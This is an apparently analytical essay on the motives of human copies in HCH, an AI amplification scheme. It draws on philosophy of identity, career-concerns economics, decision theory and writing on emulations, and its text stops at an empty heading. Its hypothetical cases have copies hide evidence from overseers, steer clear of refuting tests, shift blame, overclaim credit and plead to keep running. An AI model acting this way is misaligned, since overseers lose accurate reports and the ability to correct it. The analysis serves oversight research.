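In the simplest design, the agent values only what it perceives. The egoist in the two-copies case is like this, and keeps the 1 unit because he will not feel the other copy's pleasure. One commenter found this unsurprising, since each of us is connected only to his own nervous system. Embarrassment would work the same way in HCH, where only the copy that made the mistake would feel it.

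Another design gives the agent a fixed, detailed description of itself and makes it value the welfare of anyone who fits that description. At the moment of copying, both copies fit any description of Hugh that covers his memories and character. If both still fit when one of them has to choose, the chooser gives away the 2 units. Dai says humans could not have started out this way, since they are not born with such descriptions, but they might have changed themselves into agents of this kind.

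In the remaining design, the agent starts by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Two copies of such an agent would still care about each other immediately after copying, because they would have observed all the same things. They would stop at the first difference in what they observed. In HCH this would happen when each copy read its question, or perhaps earlier if their surroundings differed.

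Dai pointed out that neither the agent that values its perceptions nor the one that keeps narrowing its concern would be content with its own design. A person who found that his concern narrowed in this way might freeze his values as they were. Or he might decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and return to his earlier values, which would not be selfish at all. Dai did not know which was right.

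Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent doesn't need a detailed description of itself, because it can point to itself. He compared this to a file offset, a number that specifies how far into its stored data a computer should look. Moving the whole computer doesn't change which data the number picks out, but moving only the number to a computer with different files does.

Nesov's comparison extends easily to cloning the whole computer, though he was not discussing that case. After the cloning, the number on each machine picks out that machine's own data. The data are identical at first, but a change to one machine does not affect the other. If Hugh's self-interest works like this, a wish Hugh had about himself before the copying is about a different individual in each copy afterwards.

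Lewis discusses an example that supports Nesov's view. Rudolf Lingens, a character of Perry's, is an amnesiac lost in a library. He wants to find his way out, although he doesn't know his name and has read a biography of himself without recognising it. He can't be using a detailed description of Rudolf Lingens to work out whose escape to care about. A wish for fame might be different, because the public attaches fame to a name, and someone who had forgotten his name might not care what people said about the person with that name.

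### Dr. Evil's duplicate

A copy that does not know which copy it is may look after the others for purely selfish reasons. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable base on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. An organisation that never lies sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and Dup is reading the same message. The organisation will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders within ten minutes.

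Elga argues that it is beside the point whether Dr. Evil cares what happens to duplicates, because he can no longer be sure that he isn't Dup. Elga thinks he should consider the two possibilities equally likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that torture would be a loss of 10 for him and giving up the plan a loss of 4. If he surrenders, there is a 50% chance that he is Dr. Evil and loses the plan, an expected loss of 2. If he refuses, there is a 50% chance that he is Dup and faces torture, an expected loss of 5, so he should surrender.

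Elga's argument for equal probabilities uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Each must consider four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga claims that Al's probabilities should satisfy

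P(heads) = 0.1,

P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1,

P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1.

Al knew the chance of heads before he slept and has learned nothing about the toss since, so his probability for heads should still be 0.1. Learning that he is Al would give him no evidence about the coin either. The controversial condition is "HA or TD" (heads and he is Al, or tails and he is the duplicate). To defend it, Elga changes the experiment so that only one of the two men wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows that HA or TD is true. Elga argues that he still has no evidence about the toss, so his probability for heads should stay at 0.1.

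Both conditional probabilities equal P(HA) divided by the probability of the condition, so the two conditions must be equally probable. TA and TD are therefore equally likely, at 0.45 each, and HA and HD have probability 0.05 each. Adding the probabilities of TA and HA, Al should give probability 0.5 to being Al.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, treating a person who has no idea of the odds as if he knew them, and that they can lead to incoherent views. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find the principle reasonable and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. Even if he doesn't consider the odds equal, with the figures above he should surrender if he thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that he is Dup.

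Dr. Evil never comes to care about Dup. If he found proof that he was the one on the moon, he would go back to his plan. Copies of Hugh have something close to such proof, because a copy reading the flood question can tell that it is the flood copy. Once it reads the question, it no longer has a selfish reason to protect its siblings in case it is one of them. The parent could keep several copies uncertain about which one they are by sending them all the same text, but it would probably get the same answer from each.

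If a question arrives without a covering note, the copy answering it may not know whether a parent copy or the city sent it. A copy that cares about public credit then has to consider that the city might publish its answer.

### Aims that mention nobody

Hugh's motives fall into three groups, depending on whom they are about. One group is impersonal aims, which can be stated without mentioning the person who has them. For example, Hugh may want the city to get a correct estimate, or want as few people as possible to lose their homes. For these aims, u(w, i) in the notation above is the same for every i, so every copy ranks the possible outcomes the same way, whatever it has read and wherever it is in the tree.

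Suppose the parent has one hour of budget left and asks whether to spend it checking the flood copy's hasty correction or refining the barrier's price. A flood copy with only impersonal aims will recommend refining the price if it thinks the price is the weaker figure, even though its own work will then go unchecked.

An impersonal aim can still conflict with what the city wants, as it did for the altruistic copy with a cancer cure. Armstrong's example of an agent with no personal stake lives for a single cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips. If Hugh cared most about the birds that nest on the riverbank, which a barrier would drive away, his copies would agree to overstate the barrier's cost. Their cooperation would leave the city with a worse answer than it would get from a tree of quarrelling engineers.

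### Protecting Hugh's name

A named motive is about a particular person, picked out by name, such as a wish that Hugh be admired. Such a motive doesn't divide Hugh's copies, though it may seem selfish because Hugh is the one who has it. All the copies want the same man to be admired, and he gets the credit whichever of them finds the note about the gauge.

The copies may still have a common interest in deceiving whoever asked the question. Suppose that two years ago Hugh wrote to the city's newspaper that the river was safe, based on the gauge readings. All the copies remember the letter. The flood copy now finds the maintenance note, and an honest report would show that Hugh had misled the public. So it leaves out the note and reports one flood, and the city doesn't build a barrier it needs.

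If the flood copy had lied to win credit for itself, the parent might have caught it by asking another copy to look for mistakes. That check is of little use here, because the new copy finds the same note, remembers the same letter and has the same reason to say nothing. If the cost copy comes across the note while looking up maintenance costs, it will leave it out for the same reason, without conspiring with the other copies or even knowing of them.

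The copies might still be honest with one another. The flood copy could tell its parent about the note, trusting the parent to keep it from the city. Credit assignment inside the tree would then be accurate, even though the published answer was false. But if the city can read the messages between copies, the flood copy has reason to leave the note out of them too. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo describe a subordinate who hides compromising information to protect his boss. The flood copy is in a similar position, except that in HCH the subordinate and the boss are both Hugh.

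Concern for Hugh's reputation is sometimes a reason to disclose a mistake. If an engineer at the city is likely to find the note next month, Hugh will look better for having corrected the mistake himself. The temptation to hide a mistake is greatest when it may not come to light for a long time, as with one that would be exposed by a flood that comes on average once in 25 years. It is also strong when the question concerns something Hugh has already said or done, since on other questions he usually protects his name best by answering correctly.

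To guard against this, the city would need a reader other than Hugh, such as an engineer who can examine the gauge records independently. Adding copies of Hugh helps much less with mistakes he would rather not see than with mistakes he would be glad to find.

### Which copy gets the credit

An indexical motive is about whoever has it, such as a wish that I be admired. Only indexical motives can give the copies opposed interests. If u(w, i), the utility of outcome w to copy i, does not depend on i, every copy ranks the outcomes in the same order.

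A flood copy that wants to be the one who saved the city will not want the parent to spend its last hour on a check that would reveal how hastily the copy had worked. It has reason to pass off its lucky find as a systematic audit. The cost copy may have the same vain character, but it gains nothing from the flood copy's glory, so it has reason to suggest that the barrier's price decided the matter. A parent and child can conflict in the same way. A parent that wants to look perceptive might present the gauge correction to the city as its own idea.

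Many indexical motives don't make the copies rivals. Each copy may want to understand the river, or to be honest, and all of them can succeed at once. Each may also want to stop work early, which makes the answer worse, but the flood copy can do so without preventing the cost copy from doing the same. Copies become rivals only when they want something they can't all have. Only one of three siblings can be the most useful, and if the parent insists on finding a culprit, one copy escapes blame only if another takes it. Status motives are especially likely to cause rivalry, because wanting a high rank means wanting others to rank lower.

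Hugh probably has motives from all three groups. A simple way to combine them is

u(w, i) = a × (quality of the answer) + b × (Hugh's reputation) + c × (credit that goes to i),

where a, b and c are the weights Hugh gives to each. The copies share the weights. They also share the first two quantities, but each has its own value for the last. Even if c is small, it can decide what a copy does when the other terms hardly vary. The flood copy may believe that its corrected figure is right, and that a false account of how it found the figure will do no harm. A slight wish for credit could then be enough to make it lie.

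It is hard to say how much of Hugh's vanity belongs under b and how much under c. Before Hugh was copied, praise for Hugh was always praise for "me", so he never had to choose between the two. He could sincerely say that he wanted to be admired without knowing whether his copies would be happy to see one another admired. Neither Collman's claim about non-selfish values nor the fact that the copies are identical settles this.

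### Whether a copy has reason to prefer itself

Derek Parfit's work on personal identity suggests that Hugh would be unreasonable to draw a sharp line between himself and his copies. People normally think it rational to care more about their own future than about other people's. As Moore and Gottlieb explain in *Never forget where you came from*, Parfit asked what could justify this. His Branch Line case counts against the obvious answer, that the future person will be me. In this case, a machine makes a replica of a man and leaves the original alive. Parfit thinks the man has just as much reason for special concern about the replica as about himself, even though the replica is a different person.

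Parfit concludes that personal identity is not what matters. If anything justifies special concern for one's own future, it is Relation R, his term for psychological continuity and connectedness, such as links of memory and character. He distinguishes the Moderate View, on which Relation R justifies this concern, from the Extreme View, on which nothing does.

Both views weaken a flood copy's reason to outdo its siblings. Two siblings in HCH, who were the same person until the copying, are in much the same position as the man and his replica in the Branch Line case. Relation R comes in degrees, and an hour of separate work weakens it only slightly. The flood copy therefore seems to have almost as much reason to care about the cost copy as about itself, though the two are connected through Hugh's past. If the Extreme View is right, the flood copy has no special reason to care about itself.

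However, what Hugh has reason to feel may differ from what he feels. Parfit wrote that evolution would favour animals with special concern for their own futures, since animals without it would be more likely to die before passing on their genes. He thought this explanation neither supports nor undermines the claim that the concern is justified. But if evolution gave Hugh this concern, his copies will have it too, whether or not it is justified. Even a copy that agreed with Parfit might therefore be hurt when its parent praised a sibling.

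We also can't infer from evolution exactly whom this concern would be about after copying. As Armstrong points out, duplication was not part of our evolutionary history, so we should not expect to have good intuitions about it. Hugh's concern might attach to one body, to one stream of experience or to anyone who remembers his childhood. For his ancestors, these were all the same person. Experiments could help settle which of them applies to real people.

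Moore and Gottlieb defend ordinary selfishness differently. They suggest that personal identity may be a biological reality that holds in realistic life events, even if not in science fiction. A theory of rational concern might need to cover only the realistic events, particularly if the science fiction is impossible. This may be a good defence of saving for one's own retirement, but it is less help to a copy in HCH, which could exist only if something like the science fiction came true.

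Parfit's argument also concerns people's future wellbeing, and a wish for credit need not have much to do with that. In its last ten minutes, the flood copy may simply want to be the one who found the note, even if it cares equally about the later happiness of all the copies.

Suppose, however, that Parfit completely persuaded the copies, changing their feelings as well as their beliefs. They would then resemble the people Armstrong calls copy-altruistic, who are selfish towards outsiders but don't mind whether they or one of their copies gets the chocolate. They would have no reason to steal credit from each other, but each would be as reluctant to expose another copy's mistake to the city as to expose its own.

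## What a copy that lives for one question has to gain by working or shirking

People often claim credit at work because they expect it to bring a raise, a better post or more interesting assignments. A single-question copy can't use a reputation this way, because nobody will run it again, so it lacks one common reason to misreport who deserves credit. But the same hopes also keep many people working when nobody is watching. Reading old river records is dull, and only the copy that reads them is bored. Without a career to protect, the flood copy has less reason to do that reading, though it also has less reason to lie about the records.

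### Working for the next wage

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999) models how a worker's concern for his career affects his work. The worker has no contract that pays for results. Employers don't know how able he is, but they learn from what he produces, and in each period they pay him the value of the output they expect from him. Good results today therefore bring higher wages later, which Holmstrom calls an "implicit contract".

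A version with two periods is enough to show how this works. Output in period t is

yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ,

where η is the worker's ability, aₜ is his effort and εₜ is luck. Employers see only the total. They start with an estimate m of his ability, which has precision h (one divided by its variance), and luck averages zero and has precision k. Effort costs the worker g(a), and each further unit costs him more than the last.

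Suppose employers expect him to put in effort a* in the first period. When they see y₁, they subtract a* and treat the rest as a noisy measurement of his ability. Their new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = [h × m + k × (y₁ − a*)] / (h + k).

One more unit of effort raises y₁ by one unit, so it raises the estimate, and with it the second wage, by k / (h + k). If a unit of next period's wage is worth δ to the worker today, he keeps adding effort until

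g′(a₁) = δ × k / (h + k),

where g′(a₁) is the cost of the last bit of effort. With δ = 0.9 and equal precisions, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each unit of effort produces a full unit of output, so he stops well before the point where more effort would cost more than it produced. In the second period there is no later wage, the right-hand side is zero, and he makes no costly effort at all.

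Employers can work out how hard the worker has reason to try in the first period, and they allow for it, so his effort doesn't fool them. He has to try anyway, because if he slacked off they would mistake his poor output for low ability.

A single-question copy is always in its last period, so in the model it would make no effort. A real Hugh would do some of the work willingly, out of interest or habit, so zero effort in the model is better read as no effort beyond that.

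The model extends easily to credit bending if the worker can also add polish, which makes his output look better to employers but is worth nothing to them, and which costs him as much as effort does. The flood copy's false claim to have audited the gauge records would be polish. A unit of polish raises the worker's later wage as much as a unit of real work, so in the first period he does both until the marginal cost of each reaches 0.45. In the last period he does neither. Whether an organisation would be better off without career concerns depends on how much of what its members do for their reputations is useful.

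A copy with no career also has less reason to hide that it shirked. An employee who wrote "I took this figure from the first table I found" might suffer for it, but a single-question copy risks only some embarrassment. The admission helps the parent, which can then ask a fresh copy whether the figure is right. That copy may not feel like working either, but checking the figure is its whole task, and it would be hard to answer without looking.

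### One check among a thousand

Copies that have nothing to gain for themselves may still work because they care about the answer. In the theory of teams, members care only about their shared goal. If copies find effort unpleasant, they are not quite a team in this sense, because each would rather another copy did the dull part.

Let V be the value of a correct final answer, and let Δ be the amount by which one copy's extra check raises the chance of getting it. The check costs c to the copy that makes it. Let w be the weight Hugh puts on the shared aim compared with his own comfort. A copy that looks only at the effect of its own check will make it if

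w × V × Δ > c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that V = 10,000, c = 1 and w = 0.1, and that checks by all 1,000 copies would together add 0.5 to the chance of success. If every check contributes equally, Δ is 0.0005. One check is then worth 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 to the copy that makes it. That is less than c, so the copy skips the check, and the others skip theirs for the same reason. But if one copy could choose a policy for all of them, the checks would be worth 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 500 to it, against the same c of 1 for its own check.

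This is ordinary free-riding. A copy will skip its own check if w is below 0.2, but will want all the copies, itself included, to check if w is above 0.0002. Copying Hugh doesn't narrow the range between these values, but it gives every copy the same w. An organisation of 1,000 different people will probably contain a few who care enough to check regardless of what the rest do, whereas a tree of Hughs will contain none if Hugh is not such a person.

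Free-riding is mainly a problem for large trees. The flood case has only four copies at the top, and a wrong flood estimate can by itself lead the city to the wrong decision, so the flood copy's check matters a great deal. Christiano's ten-level tree has about 1.1 billion copies. If their checks together also added 0.5 to the chance of success, a copy with w = 0.1 would check its work only if the answer were worth at least 22 billion times the trouble of checking. Some questions may be worth that much, but a copy pricing steel at the bottom of the tree may not know that its work is for one of them.

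The value of one copy's work may also depend on what the others do. Suppose that a single slip anywhere ruins the final answer, and that each of the 1,000 copies has a 0.2% chance of making one unless it checks its work. If a copy expects all the others to check, its own check adds 0.002 to the chance of success. That is worth 2 to it, so it checks. If it expects none of the others to check, the answer will probably be wrong anyway, so its own check adds only about 0.00027, worth 0.27, and it skips the check. Everyone checking and everyone skipping are therefore both equilibria. A copy in this tree needs to know what the others will do, and it can make a good guess by asking what Hugh would do.

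Hugh may also want to answer the question in front of him correctly for its own sake. A check that makes the steel price more likely to be right is then worth making, however large the tree is. People who take pride in their work are often like this. But such a copy may keep refining a steel price that makes no difference to the city.

### Choosing for all the copies

One check is worth 0.5 and the policy of checking is worth 500, so it matters whether a copy may reason as if it were choosing the policy. The case for reasoning this way is strongest when two copies start in the same state, receive the same text and respond deterministically, because then one can't check while the other skips.

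Philosophers call a version of this problem the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the players are exact duplicates, they will certainly make the same choice, and philosophers disagree about whether this gives them a reason to cooperate.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act causes. A flood copy that checks its work doesn't cause its siblings to check theirs, so it can't count their checking as a reason to check. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. This favours checking, because if the flood copy checks, that is evidence that copies like it are checking too. A more recent family of theories treats the agent as choosing the output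 of a procedure that runs in many places at once, which also favours checking. Hugh's copies will all share his view of decision theory. If he accepts the causal theory, a thousand copies may all skip their checks, even though each wishes the others had checked.

For copies who accept the evidential argument, the remaining question is how alike their choices are. Let r be the difference between the probability that another copy checks if this one does and the probability that it checks if this one skips. The check is then worth

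w × V × Δ × (1 + 999r).

With the figures above, this outweighs the effort once r exceeds about a tenth of a percentage point, so a very loose connection is enough. But if w were 0.001, a check on its own would be worth only 0.005, and r would have to be about 20%.

The copies in HCH usually receive different questions, which makes r smaller. The flood copy is deciding whether to have someone go over a hasty correction, and the cost copy is deciding whether to look for a second price. They have the same character, but each decision also depends on how dull the check is, how much time is left and how suspicious the figure looks. If the flood copy skips its check because it never bothers with a last check, it learns a good deal about what the cost copy will do, but it learns nothing if the reason is that the old records are illegible.

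A copy's knowledge of Hugh can also reduce r. The flood copy remembers years of Hugh's work habits. If he nearly always skips the last check, the copy already expects its siblings to skip theirs, and its own unusual diligence may only show that its question was unusual.

Hugh may also tend to treat his own case as an exception. The copy pricing steel can tell itself that everyone ought to check, but that its own figure hardly matters. If Hugh has this tendency, so do hundreds of his copies, and their actual policy is to check unless they can think of an excuse.

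Kindness between copies could even make things worse. Suppose each copy minds the other 999 copies' boredom as much as its own, but counts the city's safety only once. It would then compare a benefit of 500 with a total cost of 1,000 and conclude that nobody should check, even though the checks would be worth 5,000 to the city.

Hugh can avoid the dispute about decision theory by making up his mind before anyone copies him. His one decision then causes what a thousand copies do later, so he should resolve to check even under causal decision theory. But the copies may not keep the resolution, which was also the difficulty for Dai's egoist. A parent can also write "check your figures" into every question it sends. Copies who want to do what they are told will then check, though the parent still can't see whether they did.

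Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. He argues that any number of copies with stable, identical motivations could solve collective action problems, such as free-riding, even without laws to make them. But the thousand copies in the example have identical motivations, and they still skip their checks if each considers only the effect of its own check. Shulman's conclusion fits his "superorganisms" better, because he defines these as groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A commenter on Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, made the same distinction, saying that copies who all believed "the individual is paramount" would gain little from sharing that value.

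### What Hugh expects to happen next

A copy's effort depends on what it believes about its future, and that belief may be false. Suppose Hugh, whose answers Christiano's machine returns, is sitting in an office and expects to collect his pay at five and go home. An exact copy of him in an identical office would expect the same. The copy would work for that pay, and might polish its answer for its employer, even though it will exist only long enough to answer one question.

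In Holmstrom's model, a worker's effort depends on whether it expects to earn a later wage. A copy that gives this a probability p works until the marginal disutility of effort reaches p × 0.45. This is 0.45 for a copy that is sure it is going home, zero for one that knows it will end, and 0.225 for one that considers the two equally likely. Its motive to add polish is also proportional to p. The city could therefore get more work out of the copies by keeping them ignorant of their situation, but it would also get more polish, and it would be deceiving them.

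The behavior of a model that imitates Hugh may depend more on what Hugh believed while he wrote the training examples than on anything true of the model itself. The real Hugh has a salary and a reputation, and the model can write like someone who expects a salary without expecting one. Running the model only once on each question would not remove the effects of Hugh's career concerns, because those effects are already in the examples.

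This gives developers some influence over the imitation's habits. Paying Hugh according to how well his answers hold up a year later gives him reason to do careful work, which the model can learn from, while paying him according to how thorough an answer looks when he gives it can teach the model to look thorough. Developers could also ask Hugh to imagine that he will cease to exist after each answer, but he would know that this was false, and it is hard to say how closely his answers would resemble those of someone who believed it.

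### Refusing to be the copy

A copy that knows its situation might not agree to work at all. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* includes a dialogue about this, written to help readers picture "digital people", computer simulations of particular people. We can use this thought experiment to find out what a copy might object to, but not how many copies would object.

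In the dialogue, a digital person has a deadline at work and hires a company to make a temporary copy of him, only half listening to the explanation. He goes to sleep and wakes up alone in a hotel room. When he joins a video call, he sees himself on the other end and learns that he is the copy. The original wants him to write the first half of a report, after which the copy's life will end.

The copy protests that he wanted to make a copy, not be one. The original, reading from the company's notes, offers him dinner that evening with their favourite people at their favourite restaurant. The original says the copy will then go to sleep and carry on tomorrow as the original, having lost only the memory of one day. The copy still thinks this might be dying. The original points out that refusing won't change that. If the copy doesn't work, he will spend the day in the hotel room, miss the dinner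 and go to sleep anyway, and they will miss the deadline.

Karnofsky imagines that some people would go ahead at this point. If a copy still refuses, the original makes two more offers. If the copy does the work, he can retire to a community of other retired copies, where everyone lives very slowly compared with the original. Or he can stay at normal speed as, in effect, the original's identical twin, but then neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again.

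The copy can enjoy the dinner before the copy ends, so this reward might replace some of the incentive that a career would provide. But the original has to provide the dinner the same evening, perhaps before anyone knows whether the report is any good. He can more easily make it conditional on receiving half a report than on whether the copy checked its figures.

The offers also improve each time the copy refuses. A copy that had listened properly to the company would know this and have reason to hold out, even if it didn't much mind ending. The two men were the same person the night before, and they are now bargaining over the rest of one man's life. Karnofsky thinks most people would imagine such a conversation before deciding to make a copy, so those who went ahead might be less inclined to refuse.

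The basic version of HCH doesn't allow this kind of bargaining, because a copy can only return an answer. It could still refuse to do the work and return something else, such as a plea to its parent to keep it running. The parent might sympathise, since it is also a Hugh with less than an hour left.

Wentworth expects copies of himself to refuse for a different reason. He pictures a tree of Johns in which most politely refuse to take part as soon as they see the arrangement, because they don't expect it to work. Some might agree to test it first. Offering them dinner or retirement would not address their doubts about the procedure.

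A wish to go on existing could also distort the answers of copies that cooperate. Even a child that shares its parent's aims might exaggerate how much an extra hour would improve its answer, because it would also live an hour longer. If the parent has one hour left to give, each of the three siblings in the flood case may overstate how much its own question needs that hour.

### Workers made for an hour

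Robin Hanson, the economist whose doubts about coordination had troubled Dai, expects people to get used to being temporary copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecasts an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most jobs. Most ems are short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. An em makes a spur at the start of a workday, and the spur retires or ends before the day is over. Many of the spurs' tasks take about an hour of subjective time.

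Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, even though nobody learns from doing the task. Shulman describes one way to get such a saving. People do much better work when they are rested and interested, so an employer could save an emulation's state at its best moment, run a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.

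Copying Hugh when he has slept well would also help with shirking, because an extra check would be less of a burden. If that burden were 0.4 instead of 1, the check worth 0.5 would be worth making, even for a copy that ignored what the others were doing.

One example of working life in Hanson's 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, closely resembles HCH. A software developer designs the main parts of a large program, then splits into several copies, one for each part. These copies design smaller parts and split again. When the testing is done, most of the copies end and one remains to test the larger system. This continues until a single developer is left who wrote the whole program.

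In another of Hanson's examples, a plumber splits into a thousand copies every morning. Each copy spends two hours on a plumbing job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off. He remembers a leisurely life of two-hour working days, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing a day.

Hanson thinks ems would see the end of such a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Shulman is less sure that everyone would. He says that emulations concerned only with themselves "would prefer to escape", but that many people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that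 the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that the question was about a person's successors, not about other copies made from the same original. The difference matters for a spur, which leaves behind its original and the other copies but no successor who remembers what it did.

In his reply to Shulman, Hanson argues that ems would not need special devotion to one another, because ordinary property rights and contracts would be enough. Copies could agree, before they were created, to the terms of their lives, including the terms on which those lives would end. Such agreements may deal with refusal, but they help less with careless work. A spur that is about to end can't lose future wages, so a penalty for a bad job would have to fall on its original or its fellow copies, and it would deter the spur only if the spur cared about them. In *The Age of Em* spurs do care, since the copies of one person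 form a "clan" whose members trust each other more than relatives do today, and employers can rely on the clan's reputation.

Hanson also expects ems to accept that employers will sometimes put them in simulations they can't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and be especially loyal and reliable. The flood copy might read the records more carefully if it thought the city already knew the answer and was checking on it, since such a test rewards accuracy more than polish. But the test would motivate the copy only if it expected the result to have consequences, or cared what the testers thought of Hugh.

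Hanson's account is a forecast that applies standard economics to a world nobody has observed. Even if it is right, it describes ems that have been severely selected. Firms in his scenario copy the most conscientious and adaptable workers they can find, so someone who refused to be a spur, or sulked through his hour, would rarely be copied. The designers of HCH might choose Hugh for his judgement and find out only later how he feels about ceasing to exist at the end of the hour. They could ask him beforehand, but he might not know how he would feel.

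### Copies that come back

If a parent can call a child again, the child has a later call to work for. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes an arrangement with saved states. Under that arrangement, a flood copy may hope that its parent will continue from its latest state rather than return to an earlier one.

Suppose such a copy expects three questions and values a parent's good opinion as an employee values a wage. With the same figures as before, its first answer affects the parent's opinion twice, with a weight of one half after the first question and one third after the second. It therefore works until the marginal disutility of effort reaches 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.72. This threshold falls to 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 on the second question and to zero on the last. The copy works less over time because it has fewer questions left and because its parent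 already has a good idea of how able it is.

But the parent of a copy in HCH starts out with a good idea of the copy's ability, because the parent is Hugh too. The parent can learn little from a child's record except what the child has learned since the copying, such as how to read river gauges well. Suppose the variance in the copies' ability is only a tenth of the variance due to luck. The weight on the first answer is then 1/11, and in the two-period case the copy works until the marginal disutility of effort reaches about 0.08, compared with 0.45 for an employee whom nobody knows. Persistent copies may therefore care less about their reputations than their resemblance to an office staff would suggest. If they stay on for years, they will come to differ more, and a parent will learn more from their records.

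The city may not know how able Hugh is. If it hires the whole tree several times, it can learn about his ability from the results, but what it learns applies equally to every copy. A copy that works hard to get the tree hired again shares the benefit with all the others, including those that did nothing, so the copies again have a reason to free-ride even though they now have a future.

A parent that calls the flood copy back can also ask which records it audited and what it found. A copy that expects this has a reason to do the audit, or at least not to claim that it did. But it may spend part of its hour preparing a story. The parent can test the story by restoring the copy's earlier state, asking for the estimate again with a slightly different question, and comparing the two accounts.

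How a parent chooses which copies to keep could matter more than how long they last. Karnofsky says a digital person could make hundreds of copies of himself to try different approaches to a problem and keep only the most successful one. Shulman suggests something similar for training, in which the best performers become the template for the next generation and the rest are deleted. If a parent in HCH did this with ten siblings, each would start with a 10% chance of surviving. If a false account of its methods raised one copy's chance to 20%, the lie would be worth a tenth of what the copy hoped to get from the rest of its life, and the other nine copies' chances would fall. The copies would have equally strong reasons to work hard and to deceive the parent. Drawing lots instead would remove the competition, but survival would no longer give the copies a reason to work.

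## Taking credit and shifting blame when nothing is paid for it

John Wentworth thinks copies would misreport their work even if they had nothing to gain. He conceded that people at his startups still distorted credit to some extent by reflex, and he argues that people in HCH would do the same. If he is right, some distortion would remain even without the incentive that Wei Dai blames, because every copy would inherit the reflex from Hugh.

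### What Wentworth expects copies to do

Wentworth predicts that people in HCH would tend to conceal evidence and arguments against their answers, avoid or bury tests that they expected to refute those answers, and blame mistakes on subquestions elsewhere in the tree. He makes the predictions about tests and blame on the condition that the copies can run experiments and exchange more than one message.

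Concealment can happen even in basic HCH. Suppose the flood copy has corrected the gauge readings and settled on one severe flood every 25 years. With three minutes left, it finds a second gauge further upstream that recorded only two severe floods in the past century. Two floods would do 1 billion in damage, which is exactly what the barrier costs, so the city would have no clear reason to build it. The upstream gauge may be a poor guide, because a tributary joins the river below it. The flood copy leaves the new figure out because it would spoil a finished paragraph, and the tributary seems a good enough reason to ignore it. The copy hasn't decided to mislead anyone, but its parent would have wanted to know about both the figure and the tributary.

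A copy in basic HCH can also avoid a test, in a mild way, by asking a child an easier question. The flood copy could ask for the strongest evidence that severe floods are rarer than one in 25 years, or it could send the corrected readings and ask whether they support the estimate. A child that gets the second question will repeat the sum and say yes, and the flood copy can then truthfully report that another copy checked its figure.

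More serious cases arise only when the copies can gather evidence from the river itself. Suppose the city will pay for one day of surveying, and the copies can order a survey and wait for the result. Past floods have left marks on the piers of an old bridge, and a surveyor could compare the heights of the marks with the corrected readings. The flood copy suspects that they won't match, so it asks the surveyor to measure the depth of the riverbed instead, which is useful to know but can't show that the correction was wrong. If the parent had already ordered a survey of the marks, the flood copy could dismiss a mismatch by describing the marks as too worn to trust.

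Blaming another part of the tree usually takes the longest exchange, because somebody has to discover the mistake and come back to ask about it. Suppose the city starts building, and its engineers find that the river rises much less than the estimate implied. The parent calls back the later state of the flood copy. The copy truthfully replies that it answered the question it received, that the official readings were bad, and that a child had checked its sum, but it doesn't mention the upstream gauge. In basic HCH, the copy would be gone before the engineers found anything, so nobody could question it.

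However, a parent in basic HCH can blame its children, because it writes its answer after they have finished and they cannot reply. It can tell the city that the flood estimate came from another copy, without mentioning that it gave that copy a badly worded question. A child can also prepare an excuse in advance, as the flood copy did earlier when it wrote that its estimate rested on the official record.

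### Gain, self-image and memory

The same false statement can have different causes. One example is the flood copy's claim that it found the gauge error through a systematic audit, when it had come across a note by chance.

The copy may have calculated that the claim would benefit it. If it hopes its parent will keep it running, and thinks parents keep careful copies, it has a reason to sound careful. It no longer has that reason if it knows that no copy ever runs again.

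The copy may instead be acting out of habit or to protect its self-image. Perhaps Hugh has opened his reports with "after a systematic audit" for twenty years because clients like it, and the copy writes the phrase without thinking, even though those clients are no longer there to reward it. Or perhaps the copy is uncomfortable with having nearly missed the note, and the word "audit" makes the hour's work look better, even to the copy itself.

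An employee might lose such a habit after a few years in a job where nobody cared about it. A single-question copy has only an hour and never learns how its answer was received. Even if one copy did lose the habit, the next would start from the same Hugh and have it again, so in basic HCH the habit could last as long as people kept using the tree.

The remaining possibility is that the copy believes what it wrote. It opened eleven files, read for fifty minutes and found the note in the last one. It remembers all eleven files but knows little about those it never opened, so the search seemed systematic to it. UCLA Anderson Review similarly attributes much of the overclaiming in groups to people knowing their own work better than everyone else's.

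Removing the reward should stop calculated lies about credit and blame, but not errors that come from wanting to think well of oneself or from remembering one's own actions best. These two causes are harder to tell apart, and both lead people to claim too much of a success. They differ after a failure, when someone who wants to think well of himself will claim too little of it and someone who simply remembers his own actions best will claim too much.

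### Remembering one's own hour

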